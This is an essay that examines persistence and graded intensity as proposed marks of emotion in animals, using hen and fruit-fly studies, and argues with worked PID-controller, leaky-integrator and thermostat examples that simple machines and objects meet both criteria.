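# Persistence and graded intensity as criteria for emotion, compared with integral and proportional control

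## Why persistence and graded intensity were proposed as marks of emotion

Persistence and graded intensity are two of the properties some scientists use to recognise an emotion in an animal that cannot report how it feels. An internal state persists if it continues after the stimulus that caused it has ended. It has graded intensity, or scalability, if it takes many levels and rises with the strength, number or nearness of the stimuli. Fear in a mouse is a common example. A dark disc expanding on the ceiling of the cage, like the shadow of a diving hawk, makes the mouse freeze or run. The freezing can last for some time, and a more pressing threat provokes a different, more vigorous defence.

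Persistence and graded intensity also occur in machines that hardly anyone thinks have emotions. A controller is a device or process that keeps a measured quantity, such as the temperature of a room, near a target value called the set point. The error is the difference between the measured quantity and the set point. In proportional control, the output is a fixed multiple of the present error, so a bigger error gets a bigger response. In integral control, the output depends on the error accumulated over time, so a disturbance still affects the output after it ends. How much this resemblance matters depends on how researchers meant the two properties to be used when they proposed them.

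### Defining emotion without feelings

In everyday English an emotion is something one feels, but scientists have never agreed on whether a research definition should include feeling. In their 2019 introduction to a dialogue between two neuroscientists, Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett listed among the open disputes how to define emotions, where their boundaries lie and whether conscious experience is central to them. The dispute affects research on animals because feeling is usually measured by verbal report, which a fly cannot give. Some researchers work around this by writing of "fear-like" or "anxiety-like" states, according to the 2025 review *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux would reserve the word "emotion" for humans and speaks of "survival circuits" in other species.

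In *Animal emotion*, Paul and Mendl (2018) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive definitions. A descriptive definition records how people use a word, and for "emotion" it has to give conscious feeling a central place. A prescriptive definition picks out the events that a scientific theory has to explain. Paul and Mendl think animal research needs a prescriptive definition, and they acknowledge that which species have emotions will depend on the definition chosen. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, for example, defines emotions as the states that rewards and punishers bring about, where a reward is something an animal will work to get. This sets a different boundary for emotion than persistence and graded intensity do.

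A functional definition is a prescriptive definition that identifies a mental state by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of or how it feels. Adolphs and Andler (2018), in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, argue for defining emotions this way. They borrow an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A dermatologist who examines a patch of red skin may be unable to tell sunburn from a chemical burn, because the skin is in the same condition either way and only its cause makes it sunburn. Likewise, they argue, nobody could identify a state as an emotion by examining the brain alone, because they would also need to know what causes the state and what it leads to.

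They also imagine alien scientists who arrive on earth with no concept of conscious experience and try to explain how its animals behave. The aliens could explain some movements, such as reflexes, from the stimulus alone. To explain the rest, they would have to assume internal states that they cannot observe directly. One class of these states, with its own recognisable properties, would roughly match what humans call emotions.

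Adolphs and Andler set feelings aside for the time being, without denying that they exist or that a finished theory will have to account for them. An obvious objection is that feeling is what makes a state an emotion. They grant that feeling seems more prominent in emotion than in vision or memory, which scientists routinely study without asking about experience, but they doubt that it could define emotion. Pain and hunger also feel good or bad and move an animal to act, so a definition based on feeling gives no principled way to separate them from fear. It also excludes infants, people who have lost their language and every other species. Adolphs and Andler don't want to start from brain anatomy either, because it would be a poor guide to the emotions of an octopus or a robot.

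Adolphs and Andler accept that a robot with quite different hardware could be in the same emotional state as an animal, as long as the structure of causes and effects was the same. If neither how a state feels nor what the system is made of counts, observable features alone must distinguish an emotion from everything else.

### The lists of 2014 and 2018

The most widely used marks of emotion come from Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*. David Anderson studies neural circuits in flies and mice, Ralph Adolphs studies people, and they wanted criteria that would apply to both. They define an emotion as an internal state of the central nervous system that is triggered by particular stimuli and causes behaviour, bodily changes and changes in thinking. This reverses William James's famous 1884 account, in which people feel afraid because they run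 from the bear. Anderson and Adolphs treat both the running and the feeling as effects of the internal state. They ask whether a fly has states with the general properties that fear, anger and other emotions share, not whether it has fear itself. They call these properties "emotion primitives".

The four proposed marks of emotion are scalability, valence, persistence and generalisation. Scalability means that a state varies in intensity: people can be annoyed, angry or enraged, and Darwin described a startled horse showing every gradation from a glance to a violent jump. Valence is the positive or negative character of a state, which shows most simply in approach and withdrawal. It is also the feature on which researchers broadly agree, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science; there is no such agreement on persistence and scalability. Examples of persistence include heart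 rate, blood pressure and stress hormones, which can stay raised for many minutes after a threat, and fruit flies that remain unusually active after a series of air puffs. Generalisation means that many kinds of stimulus can cause the same state, that the state changes many kinds of response, and that a state arising in one setting carries over into the next. For example, honeybees responded more pessimistically to ambiguous odours after experimenters had shaken them hard.

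The proposals contrast emotion with reflexes. In the knee-jerk reflex, one kind of stimulus produces one kind of brief movement, and an observer can explain the kick by the tap alone. That kind of explanation is not enough when a response persists. If an animal behaves differently now because of something that stopped a minute ago, then something in the animal has preserved the effect, and it makes sense to look for it.

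Graded intensity is weaker evidence for an inner state than persistence. A response can rise and fall with the present stimulus, as the pointer of a kitchen scale moves with the weight in the pan, with nothing stored in between. The argument for the criterion is that it separates emotions from reflexes. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, states without qualification that reflexes are all-or-none, while fear can grow from anxiety to panic. The criterion rests on this contrast, though real reflexes may not be all-or-none.

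Paul and Mendl also suggest why evolution might have favoured both properties. Graded intensity is useful because an animal should run faster when a threat is greater or nearer. Persistence is useful where threats or opportunities come in clusters, as in a stretch of ground full of predators or a rich patch of food, because the state that the first one produced will probably be needed again soon.

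Anderson and Adolphs also suspected that persistence and graded intensity might have a single source. An animal that meets a predator has to add up evidence over time, and a neural circuit that keeps a running total (an integrator) generally needs self-sustaining activity, which may continue after the input stops. Persistence would then be a by-product of how the brain represents intensity. If so, finding both properties in an animal would largely amount to finding the same thing twice.

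Adolphs and Andler's list is longer. It keeps intensity, valence and generalisation, and specifies that emotions persist for seconds to minutes. It adds that the animal appraises the stimulus (evaluates what it means for its goals or needs), that the state engages the whole organism, that it interrupts whatever the animal was doing but still allows some regulation, and that its expression can communicate. Adolphs and Andler think one broad feature, "semiflexibility", may be the most telling. A reflex takes one kind of input, gives one kind of output and lasts a brief, fixed time. Deliberate action has no preset limit on its inputs, outputs or duration. An emotion falls between the two. It accepts a limited range of inputs, which learning can widen, and produces a limited range of behaviour. It also lasts a limited time, so persistence, on this account, is one aspect of an intermediate level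 of control.

None of these authors offers the list as a definition. Anderson and Adolphs propose it as a starting point and tell researchers to look for behaviour with "some or all" of the properties. Adolphs and Andler insist that they are offering a method for arriving at a theory of emotion, not a theory itself. They compiled their features by looking for what clear examples of emotion have in common. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino regards these features as folk platitudes. Adolphs and Andler expect later work to add and remove features, and they say that an instance of emotion should show most of them but not necessarily all. In 2026 Adolphs still describes the list as provisional, and he suspects that the line between reflexes and true emotions may turn out to be a matter of convention more than discovery.

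He applies the criteria loosely in his own examples. He writes that the states behind birds' courtship rituals persist but tend to be all-or-none, which puts them somewhere between reflex and emotion. Hunger, startle and moods share some of the features, but he excludes hunger because it is not about anything in the surroundings, startle because it is too undifferentiated, and moods because they last too long. So even for the people who proposed them, persistence and grading are not enough for emotion, and the lack of one does not automatically rule it out. Others have read the list more strictly. Paul and Mendl use it more as a test for emotion than as a guide to research, taking a species with all four primitives to have a capacity for emotion in this broad sense.

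### What has to persist, and for how long

Neither paper gives a formula for persistence, but it can be defined as follows. Suppose the stimulus stops at time T. Let x(t) be the internal state at time t, and let x₀ be its resting level. The state persists if x(t) differs from x₀ by more than its ordinary fluctuation for some stretch of time after T. That stretch has to be longer than the time a signal takes to pass through the nervous system, because otherwise every response would count as persistent.

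Experimenters can seldom observe x(t), and studies that report persistence have measured quite different things. The simplest measure is whether the behaviour continues. In an essay for the Simons Foundation, Anderson and Adolphs count a mouse's freezing under the expanding disc as a sign of persistence. This is weak evidence on its own, because behaviour can continue without an inner state to sustain it, as when a diver keeps falling after leaving the board. Paul and Mendl warn that some lasting changes may only be the prolonged effects of a reflex.

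A hidden state can also persist, whether or not the animal's behaviour shows it. A mouse that has gone back to eating may still be on edge. This is the kind of persistence that matters for a theory of central states. Watching behaviour is not enough to establish it, so Anderson and Adolphs want to find neural activity that lasts as long as the freezing does.

The most informative of the three observations is that an animal may respond differently to something new after a fright, as the shaken bees did. If two animals respond differently to the same new stimulus because only one of them was frightened earlier, they must differ internally. But that difference could be fatigue or ordinary memory rather than an emotion. A dog that was once hurt at the vet's may balk at the door a year later, and it would be odd to say that it has been afraid all year.

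A response can also seem persistent because the stimulus has not really ended. Odour lingers in a chamber, wet feathers stay cold and a shocked foot may stay sore. Experimenters can avoid this problem by activating neurons directly with light, since they then know when the input stopped. Anderson and Adolphs cite male flies that kept up their courtship song for minutes after a brief activation. Bodily changes can also outlast the brain activity that caused them. A hormone already in the blood takes time to clear whatever the brain is doing by then, so a raised level an hour later shows that the brain triggered a response, but not that the brain is still producing it. Behaviour can prolong a response too, because, as Adolphs and Andler point out, what an animal does at one moment becomes a stimulus at the next. A running fly meets new surroundings, which may keep it running.

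Lasting longer does not make a state a better example of an emotion. Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, lists short duration and rapid onset among the characteristics that emotions share. The Paul Ekman Group's *Characteristics of Emotions* allows that an episode may last only a few seconds and classes anything that lasts for hours as a mood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* also gives a duration of seconds or minutes. These accounts are mostly compatible with Anderson and Adolphs, because Ekman was separating emotions from other affective states, such as moods, while Anderson and Adolphs were separating them from reflexes. Together, the two requirements give emotions a minimum and a maximum duration, as in the 2018 list. The maximum is not clear-cut. Anderson and Adolphs illustrated persistence with human anxiety and depression, which can last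 for very long periods, and Adolphs and Andler observe that sadness lasts far longer than fear.

### What it means for a state to be graded

To define grading, let X(S) be the highest level that the internal state reaches when the stimulus has strength S, which may mean force, number or nearness. The state is graded if X takes more than two values and increases with S over some range. Again, X usually cannot be observed directly, and behaviour can scale with S in different ways, which support different conclusions about X.

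A response may grow in strength, as when a hen runs faster down a runway towards better food or a hungry rat presses a lever more quickly. Paul and Mendl class these as quantitative changes. Alternatively, each response may be all-or-none but become more likely. The two are easy to confuse in group averages. Suppose that each of ten flies either stays put or runs exactly 10 mm. A weak puff of air moves two of them, so the average distance is 2 mm. A strong puff moves eight, so the average is 8 mm. The average quadruples even though no fly shows a graded response. Each fly may have a graded inner state and a threshold for running, or the flies may merely differ in how well they sense the puff. Telling these apart requires repeated trials on the same animal or measurements of what happens inside it.

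Finally, the kind of behaviour may change with the intensity of the emotion. Prey animals tend to freeze while a predator is at a distance and flee when it comes close, and an octopus switches from camouflage to squirting ink. In their Simons essay, Anderson and Adolphs interpret a switch from freezing to fleeing to fighting as a change in the intensity of one emotion. But the same sequence would appear if the animal had three separate defences, each with its own trigger distance, and no common state behind them. Some theories of human emotion treat anxiety, fear and panic as distinct emotions rather than three levels of one.

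Adolphs's account of the mouse shows that a graded internal state can produce behaviour that is not graded. Cells in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, build up a signal that tracks how imminent the predator is. Cells in the periaqueductal grey, another midbrain region, apply a threshold to that signal, so the behaviour switches rather than changing gradually. Whether the mouse freezes or runs depends on how near it is to shelter as well as on the level of the signal.

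### The criteria at work in hens and flies

Paul, Edgar and colleagues (2018), in *Examining affective structure in chickens*, tried to measure all four primitives in one test, and especially whether intensity and persistence rise and fall together. They used 48 laying hens, twelve for each of four mildly unpleasant stimuli: puffs of air, a fine water spray, a toy robotic snake and recorded alarm calls. The test box had a plain and a striped chamber in each of two colours, red and yellow. The team first recorded how long each hen spent in each chamber while it roamed freely for ten minutes. On each of the next three days, each hen spent five minutes shut in one chamber with its stimulus, and five minutes in the chamber with the same pattern but the other colour, with no stimulus. The following week, the hens roamed freely again for ten minutes on three consecutive days.

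Intensity was measured as the drop in time that a hen spent in the stimulus chamber, and persistence as the number of test days on which the drop remained. On the first test day, the air puff and the water spray had almost equal effects, with median drops of 19.4% and 20.2% of the hens' time. Avoidance after the air puff lasted two days, and on the third it no longer differed significantly from the baseline. After the water spray, the drop was still 21.3% on the third day. The snake and the alarm calls had no significant effect. Paul and colleagues conclude that intensity and persistence need not correspond.

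The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is slight. One comparison reached significance and another did not, in groups of eleven and twelve birds that the team tested in separate experiments. The team also repeated the pairing with each hen up to 90 minutes before testing on every test day, so the study never tested whether the avoidance would last three days without the stimulus. What lasted was presumably a memory of where something unpleasant happens. No emotion lasts three days by Ekman's account, or by the "seconds to minutes" of the 2018 list. The study does show that an experimenter can score the two properties separately, but its persistence score measures how long a learned aversion lasts, which is different from how long a state outlasts its cause.

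Flies can be studied over a shorter timescale. In *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2026) filmed single flies, mostly males, for ten minutes in circular arenas one centimetre across. They used how closely a fly kept to the wall as a measure of valence, since rodents in a fearful or anxious state also avoid the open centre, and the total distance it walked as a measure of arousal. Before the test, the flies had undergone one of several treatments, including hunger, isolation, loss of sleep, electric shocks and five sharp taps of the arena against a table edge.

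Most of the unpleasant treatments drove the flies towards the wall and made them walk more. The team infers scalability because longer or repeated treatments had more effect. Four days of isolation did more than two, and a second round of taps did more than the first. The team infers persistence because, in most cases, the treatment came before the test.

That inference holds for the taps. The tapping had ended by the time filming began, but the flies still kept closer to the wall during the recording, and they returned to the level of untreated flies within 30 minutes. The state began and ended on about the timescale that the 2018 list gives for emotions. Several of the other treatments are much weaker evidence of persistence, because their causes were still present during the test. Starved flies were still hungry, sleep-deprived flies were still short of sleep, and isolated flies were still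 alone in the arena.

The evidence for grading is also uneven. Most of it comes from varying how long or how often a treatment was applied, and hardly any from varying its strength. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues attribute part of the extra walking in starved flies to a known hormonal effect of hunger. When they kept flies awake into the night, wall-following rose but walking fell, possibly from exhaustion. Electric shocks made flies walk more on the first day but not on the second. In mated females, the first round of taps affected only walking, and the flies moved towards the wall only after a second round. More stimulus usually meant more response, but the two measures did not always change together. The team takes this independence as support for separate systems for valence and arousal, and states that the results have no bearing on whether flies have conscious feelings.

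A fairly cheap heating controller can also meet these standards. Suppose it keeps a running total of how far below the set point the room has been, and for how long, and runs the boiler according to that total. If someone opens a window in January, the total climbs, and it climbs faster the colder the air outside. When the window closes, the total stays high and comes down only after the room has been too warm for a while. The controller therefore has an internal state that continues after its cause has ended, takes many levels and rises with the strength of the cause. It doesn't matter that the controller is made of wire and plastic, because a functional definition doesn't depend on material. Anderson and Adolphs can reply that it lacks most of the other features on their list, which may be true. But if a heating controller has both of these features, it is unclear what an experimenter has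 established by finding them in a hen or a fly.

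## How controllers, leaky integrators and hysteresis meet the two criteria

The equations governing the heating controller with the running total can be solved by hand, and the solution shows which part of the device persists and which part is graded. Most industrial controllers work on the same principle. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) cites a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used a rule called the PID law.

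### The PID law

The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, and the law adds together one term for each:

u = Kp e + Ki ∫e dt + Kd de/dt

Here u is the controller's output, e is the error and t is time. Kp, Ki and Kd are constants, called gains, that an engineer chooses to weight each term. Åström and Murray describe the three terms as depending on present, past and anticipated future errors.

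With a gain of 4, the proportional term, Kp e, gives an output of 4 for an error of 1 degree and 8 for an error of 2 degrees. When the error returns to zero, the output does too.

The integral term, Ki ∫e dt, is a multiple of the accumulated error. An error of 1 degree that lasts ten minutes adds 10 degree-minutes to the total, and so does an error of 2 degrees that lasts five. Errors in the opposite direction subtract from it. As Boyd explains in *Integral action*, a Stanford engineering lecture, a proportional controller has a constant reaction to a constant error, while a controller with an added integral term has a growing one. If the error then falls to zero, the total stays where it is until an opposite error reduces it.

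The derivative term, Kd de/dt, depends on how fast the error is changing. Together with the proportional term, it acts as a simple forecast. If Kp is 4 and Kd is 2 minutes, the two terms add up to four times the error expected in half a minute if the error keeps changing at its present rate. An error of 1 degree growing by 0.4 degrees a minute should reach 1.2 degrees in half a minute, so the output is 4.8, where the proportional term alone would give 4. Engineers often leave out the derivative term, partly because it amplifies measurement noise. In a survey of more than a hundred boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, which Åström and Murray also cite, 94.4% of the controllers used only the proportional and integral terms. The derivative term has little bearing on persistence because it stores nothing and is zero whenever the error is steady.

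### A draught under proportional control

Suppose that y is the number of degrees by which a room is above its set point. In a cold room y is negative, and the error e is −y. With time in minutes, a simple model of the room is:

10 dy/dt = −y + u + d

The left side contains the rate at which the temperature changes. On the right, −y is the room's tendency to drift back to the temperature its usual heating maintains. The output u is any extra heating, measured in the degrees it would eventually add, and d is the effect of a draught in the same units, so a draught that would eventually cool the room by 5 degrees has d = −5. The number 10 is the room's time constant without a controller, which is the time a deviation takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting value. If the room were 5 degrees too cold when someone shut the window, it would be 1.8 degrees too cold ten minutes later.

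Now add a proportional controller with a gain of 4, so that u = −4y. The equation becomes:

10 dy/dt = −5y + d

The temperature stops changing when 5y = d. With d = −5, the room settles 1 degree below the set point and the controller supplies 4 degrees' worth of extra heat. A proportional controller can't remove the remaining degree, because it produces no extra heat when the error is zero. *PID Control*, a textbook chapter, gives a general formula for the error that a disturbance leaves behind. In this room, the error is the size of the draught divided by one plus the gain, or 5/(1 + 4) = 1 degree.

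The response is graded. If the draught doubles to 10 degrees, the error doubles to 2 degrees and the output doubles to 8, and intermediate draughts give intermediate outputs.

The response also seems to persist. Once the window is shut, d is zero and the error shrinks with a time constant of 10/5, or 2 minutes. Two minutes after the draught ends, the room is still 0.37 degrees too cold and the extra heating is 1.5. After five minutes, the extra heating is 0.3. Someone who treats the draught as the stimulus and watches the boiler will see the response outlast it by several minutes.

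But the controller has stored nothing. Its output is always four times the current error, and it lasts only because the room is still cold. If someone warmed the temperature sensor to the set point with a hand, the extra heating would stop immediately. Connecting the controller even shortens the after-effect, since it reduces the time constant from 10 minutes to 2. A gain of 9 would reduce the time constant to 1 minute and leave an error of only half a degree. This is the same problem as with the wet feathers that stay cold, because the stimulus that the controller responds to outlasts the draught.

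Real processes limit how far an engineer can raise the gain. Åström and Murray simulate a process with three delays in a row and change its set point. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17% of the requested change. The process also oscillates more as the gain rises, and at a gain of 8 it becomes unstable. The integral term is therefore useful because it removes the error without a higher gain.

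### What the integral term stores

Give the same controller an integral gain of 0.1 per minute, and let z stand for the integral term. The output is now −4y + z, and two equations describe the room and the store:

10 dy/dt = −5y + z + d

dz/dt = −0.1y

*PID Control* gives a short proof that the error must be zero if the system settles. If the room settled at a constant nonzero error, the integral term would keep growing and the output would keep changing, so the room would not have settled. The room can therefore rest only at y = 0, where z must equal 5 to cancel the draught. The controller has to accumulate 50 degree-minutes of error to reach that value.

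When the draught begins, the room cools by about 0.9 degrees in the first seven minutes and then slowly returns towards the set point. To find how slowly, we can look for solutions proportional to e^(st), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and not the error. The two equations then reduce to 10s² + 5s + 0.1 = 0, whose roots correspond to time constants of about 2 minutes and 48 minutes. The shorter one is close to the time constant under proportional control alone, and the longer one comes from the store filling and emptying.

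Now suppose the draught has lasted for several hours and someone shuts the window. The room is at the set point, but z is still 5, so the boiler is working against a draught that no longer exists. The room overshoots. It is 0.9 degrees too warm after about seven minutes, and the excess then fades with a time constant of about 48 minutes:

| Minutes after the draught ends | Room, degrees above the set point | Integral term | Total extra heating |
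|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 4.93 | 2.41 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 4.51 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.58 | 2.79 | 0.46 |
| 60 | 0.31 | 1.49 | 0.25 |

In this case the controller's integral term, z, outlasts the draught. It is also graded, since after a 10-degree draught z would be 10 and the overshoot would be 1.8 degrees, with the same time constants. The integral term therefore satisfies both definitions without any qualification about cold rooms or warm sensors.

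The integral term has no leak, so it fades only because the overshoot is an error in the opposite direction, which gradually cancels the total. If the sensor broke as the draught ended and read exactly the set-point temperature from then on, z would stay at 5 indefinitely. Boyd warns engineers not to run a system with integral action while its feedback loop is open.

The 48 minutes depend on the integral gain, which an engineer could easily set to give whatever duration a theory of emotion specified. Forty-eight minutes is longer than the "seconds to minutes" that Adolphs and Andler give for emotions, but raising the gain from 0.1 to 0.5 would reduce the long time constant to about 7 minutes. Above about 0.6, the room would begin to swing between too warm and too cold. Boyd shows the same trade-off for a heated metal plate, where an integral gain of 0.2 corrects the temperature slowly, a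 gain of 8 makes it oscillate and a gain of about 2 is a reasonable compromise.

The store also provides the benefit that Paul and Mendl suggested for persistence in animals, whose threats tend to come in clusters. The first draught cooled the room by 0.9 degrees. If a second 5-degree draught starts ten minutes after the first ends, the room falls only about 0.16 degrees below the set point, because the room is still slightly too warm when it starts and most of the stored heating remains.

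Under proportional control, the output after ten minutes of draught is almost the same as after an hour, whereas the integral term keeps climbing. After ten minutes, the integral term has reached 0.76 in a 5-degree draught and 1.52 in a 10-degree draught. But the weaker draught also brings it to 1.52 if it lasts just under twenty minutes, so the same value can result from a strong stimulus or a long one. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues found that longer isolation had a stronger effect on flies, as one would expect of a state that accumulates. This grading by duration does not show that the state would also be higher under a more severe treatment of the same length.

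### Persistence as a fault

Engineers add the integral term to remove a lasting error, but its after-effect is often a nuisance. Åström and Murray illustrate one such problem, called integrator windup, with a simulation of a car's cruise control. Five seconds in, the car reaches a hill so steep that the throttle opens fully. The car slows down and then gradually regains speed, while the integral term keeps growing because the car is still too slow. The car is back at its set speed after about 25 seconds, but by then the integral term is so large that the controller's output is still above full throttle, so the car accelerates past the set speed and settles only at about 40 seconds.

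During windup, the throttle stays fully open and would do the same on a steeper hill, so an observer who looked only at the throttle would see no grading. The controller's integral term, however, can take many levels and would rise further on a steeper hill. Similarly, an animal already running as fast as it can might show no response to a greater threat even if an internal state had risen.

The usual fix is to reduce the integral term using the difference between the throttle setting the controller commands and the setting the engine can deliver. In Åström and Murray's simulation this removes the large overshoot. Adolphs describes the listed features of emotion as ones an engineer would build into an artificial system so that emotions could do their job. Persistence may well be useful to an animal, but in the cruise control it can be an unwanted by-product of a store that serves another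 purpose, so finding persistence in an animal is not yet evidence that it is useful there.

### Leaky integrators

A leaky integrator is a variable that adds up its input while steadily losing part of what it has stored. A bucket with a small hole is a rough example. The variable needs no set point and no error, and a single equation describes it:

dx/dt = −x/τ + s(t)

Here x is the stored quantity, s(t) is the input and τ is the time constant. The term −x/τ is the leak, which is faster when more is stored. Suppose that τ is 30 seconds, and that the input consists of brief pulses, each of which raises x by 1. One pulse arrives every ten seconds. In the ten seconds between pulses x falls to 72% of its value, because e^(−10/30) = 0.717. After the second pulse it is therefore 1 + 0.717, after the third it is 1 + 0.717 + 0.717², and so on:

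| Number of pulses | Level just after the last pulse | Seconds until x falls below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 21 |
| 5 | 2.86 | 52 |
| 10 | 3.40 | 58 |

The leaky integrator meets both criteria. Its level, x, rises with the number of pulses, but it flattens out and cannot exceed 3.53 at this rate. It also rises with their strength, and doubling the strength doubles every value in the middle column. It rises with their frequency too, and the limit falls to 1.58 when pulses are 30 seconds apart. After the last pulse, x stays raised for a measurable time.

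An imaginary fly runs whenever x is above 0.5 and otherwise sits still. It runs for 21 seconds after a single puff of air and for 52 seconds after the last of five. The running is all-or-none, but its duration depends on the number of puffs. Researchers infer a persistent, scalable state in real flies from roughly this pattern, and one equation with one time constant is enough to produce it.

Anderson and Adolphs suspect that persistence may simply follow from the way neural circuits produce graded intensity. In the equation, this is true of grading by the number of stimuli but not of grading by their strength. If τ is cut from 30 seconds to 1 second, x falls almost to zero between pulses. The level after ten pulses is then still 1.00, so grading by number disappears along with the persistence. Grading by strength survives, because a pulse of size 2 still raises x to 2. To add up stimuli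 separated in time, a state must outlast each of them by at least the length of the gap, but it need not outlast a single stimulus at all to rise with its strength.

A leaky integrator with one time constant and one threshold also links duration to intensity. Doubling the starting level always adds the same amount to the time the level takes to fall to the threshold, about 21 seconds in this example, and two states that start at the same level last equally long. The hens that Paul and colleagues tested don't fit this pattern, because their avoidance of the air puff and the water spray began at about the same level but did not last equally long. If that result is sound, a single leaky integrator with a fixed threshold can't explain it, but two with different time constants could.

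### The perfect integrator as a limit

As τ increases, the leak shrinks towards zero and x comes closer to simply adding up its input. After five of the same pulses, x is 2.86 if τ is 30 seconds, 4.68 if it is 300 seconds and 4.97 if it is 3,000 seconds. It then takes 52 seconds, about 11 minutes and almost two hours, respectively, for x to fall below 0.5. In a perfect integrator, which has no leak, x would reach exactly 5 and stay there without further input.

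The integral term of the PID law and a turnstile counter that nobody resets are both perfect integrators, and both persist in the sense defined earlier. Some accounts of emotion also set a maximum duration, and a perfect integrator would hold its value for longer than that unless an opposite input brought it down. The leaky integrator with a time constant of 30 seconds fits those accounts better.

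One way to build an integrator that hardly leaks is to use a component that changes slowly. Another is to take a leaky component and use feedback to replace what leaks away. *PID Control* describes an early method of obtaining integral action that works in the second way. The controller's output is u = Ke + I, where K is a gain and I is a delayed copy of the output itself. The delay is a leaky component that moves towards u at a rate set by a constant Ti:

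Ti dI/dt = u − I

But u − I is Ke, so Ti dI/dt = Ke. The leak cancels out, and I accumulates the error without loss. This works only if the feedback is accurate. If it replaced only 90% of what leaked away, a component with a time constant of 30 seconds would behave like one with a time constant of 300 seconds, a large improvement but not a perfect integrator.

Adolphs mentions biological counterparts of both methods when he discusses how nervous systems might produce scalable and persistent states. Neurons can excite one another in loops or release slow-acting chemicals such as neuropeptides. If a network's feedback nearly cancels the leak at every level of activity, the network has a continuous range of nearly stable states, called a line attractor. Some researchers have reported one in the hypothalamus of mice. Integral feedback also occurs in living things, including bacteria.

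### Hysteresis in a thermostat

A state can persist without being graded. One example is a household thermostat with hysteresis, meaning that its present state depends on its past. Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, describes a thermostat with two modes, off and on. In a slightly simplified version, the heater comes on when the temperature falls to 19 degrees, goes off when it reaches 21, and stays as it is in between. At 20 degrees the heater may therefore be on or off, depending on whether the temperature last reached 19 or 21.

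The manual for the simulation program Vensim explains why the two thresholds differ. With a single threshold, the furnace would keep switching on and off as the temperature wavered around it. The gap lets the temperature drift up and down within a comfortable range.

Henzinger's equations determine how long each mode lasts. The temperature x changes at a rate of −0.1x while the heater is off and 5 − 0.1x while it is on. If time is in hours, the room takes an hour to cool from 21 degrees to 19, and the heater takes 40 minutes to bring it back. If a door blows open and the temperature drops just below 19 degrees, the heater comes on and the room soon passes 19 degrees again. The condition that switched the heater on has gone, but the heater runs for another 40 minutes. This persistence comes from the switch itself, unlike the persistence of the proportional controller's output.

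The heater is either on or off, so its state is not graded. It is no more "on" when the room is at 10 degrees than when it is at 18. Likewise, a single push of a light switch keeps the light on all night, and a harder push doesn't make it brighter.

Even so, some measurements of the thermostat would look graded. If a blast of cold air cools the room to 17 degrees, the heater runs for about 78 minutes to warm it to 21, and if the blast cools it to 15 degrees, the heater runs for about 113 minutes. An experimenter who recorded total running time or total fuel burned would find that a stronger stimulus produced a larger response. The total doesn't show that the heater is always either on or off, just as the average didn't show that each fly either ran 10 mm or stayed put.

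A thermostat with a single threshold has no hysteresis, but the system can still have some persistence. In NetLogo's *Thermostat*, a teaching simulation, a heater comes on below the desired temperature and goes off once the room reaches it. This rule has no memory, but the simulated thermometer's reading is an average over the last ten steps, so a brief dip in temperature affects the reading for up to ten steps after the dip ends, and a deeper dip affects it more. Even a thermostat this simple can therefore contain a variable that is both persistent and graded, though the variable is in the sensor rather than the switch.

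A system with hysteresis can still have graded states. A steel needle stroked with a magnet stays magnetised after the magnet is gone, and within limits a stronger magnet leaves it more strongly magnetised. A household thermostat is not graded because it lacks a range of stable levels.

### Warm stones and struck bells

A system can meet both criteria without a controller. A stone that has lain in the sun stays warm after sunset, and it is warmer if the sun was stronger or shone for longer. Åström and Murray point out that a first-order model, the same kind of equation as the leaky integrator's, is enough when a single variable captures all the mass, momentum or energy that a system stores. Their examples are the water level in a tank and the speed of a car. The temperature of a small stone is similar. If the stone's time constant is one hour and it is 20 degrees warmer than the air at sunset,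 it will be about 7 degrees warmer than the air after one hour and just under 3 degrees warmer after two.

A struck bell also meets both criteria. It sounds for several seconds, though the blow lasts only a few thousandths of a second, and a harder blow makes a louder sound. If the vibration's amplitude decays with a time constant of 4 seconds, doubling the initial amplitude keeps the bell audible for almost 3 seconds longer, by the same calculation that gave the extra 21 seconds for the leaky integrator.

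Passive objects can be nearly perfect integrators too. Boyd observes that some systems have integration built in, such as a mass pushed by a force. The speed of a puck on very smooth ice depends on all the pushes it has received. It keeps moving after the last push, and it moves faster after harder or more numerous pushes in the same direction.

The stone, the bell and the puck meet both criteria, although they have no set point and correct nothing. The integral controller meets them because it contains a store that fills in proportion to its input and empties slowly, not because it regulates anything. The thermostat with two thresholds does regulate temperature, but its on-off state fails the criterion of graded intensity. Persistence and graded intensity are therefore poor evidence of control as well as of emotion. Anderson and Adolphs would still exclude the stone, but only because they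 define an emotion as a state of the central nervous system.

### Which variable to observe

An observer has to decide what counts as the stimulus and which variable counts as the state before applying either criterion, and the result can depend heavily on these choices. In the heated room with the integral controller, the temperature is within 0.03 degrees of the set point three hours into a steady draught. Someone with only a thermometer would find no effect of the draught, strong or weak, but after the window was shut they would see the room warm by almost a degree with no draught to explain it. Someone watching the boiler would see a steady output that matched the strength of the draught and mostly disappeared within seven minutes of the window closing. At that point, someone who could read the integral term would find that 90% of it remained.

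Experimenters who study animals are usually in the position of someone reading the thermometer or watching the boiler. The same device can appear to meet or fail the two criteria depending on which variable is observed, so the table lists the mechanisms by observed variable.

| Mechanism | Variable observed | Stimulus | Persists after the stimulus? | Graded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional controller | Output | Error | No | Yes |
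| Proportional controller | Output | Draught | Yes, for a few minutes, because the room is still cold | Yes |
| Derivative term | Output | Change in the error | No | Yes, with the speed of the change |
| Proportional-integral controller | Room temperature | Draught | Yes, but in the opposite direction | Yes |
| Proportional-integral controller | Integral term | Draught | Yes | Yes, with strength and duration |
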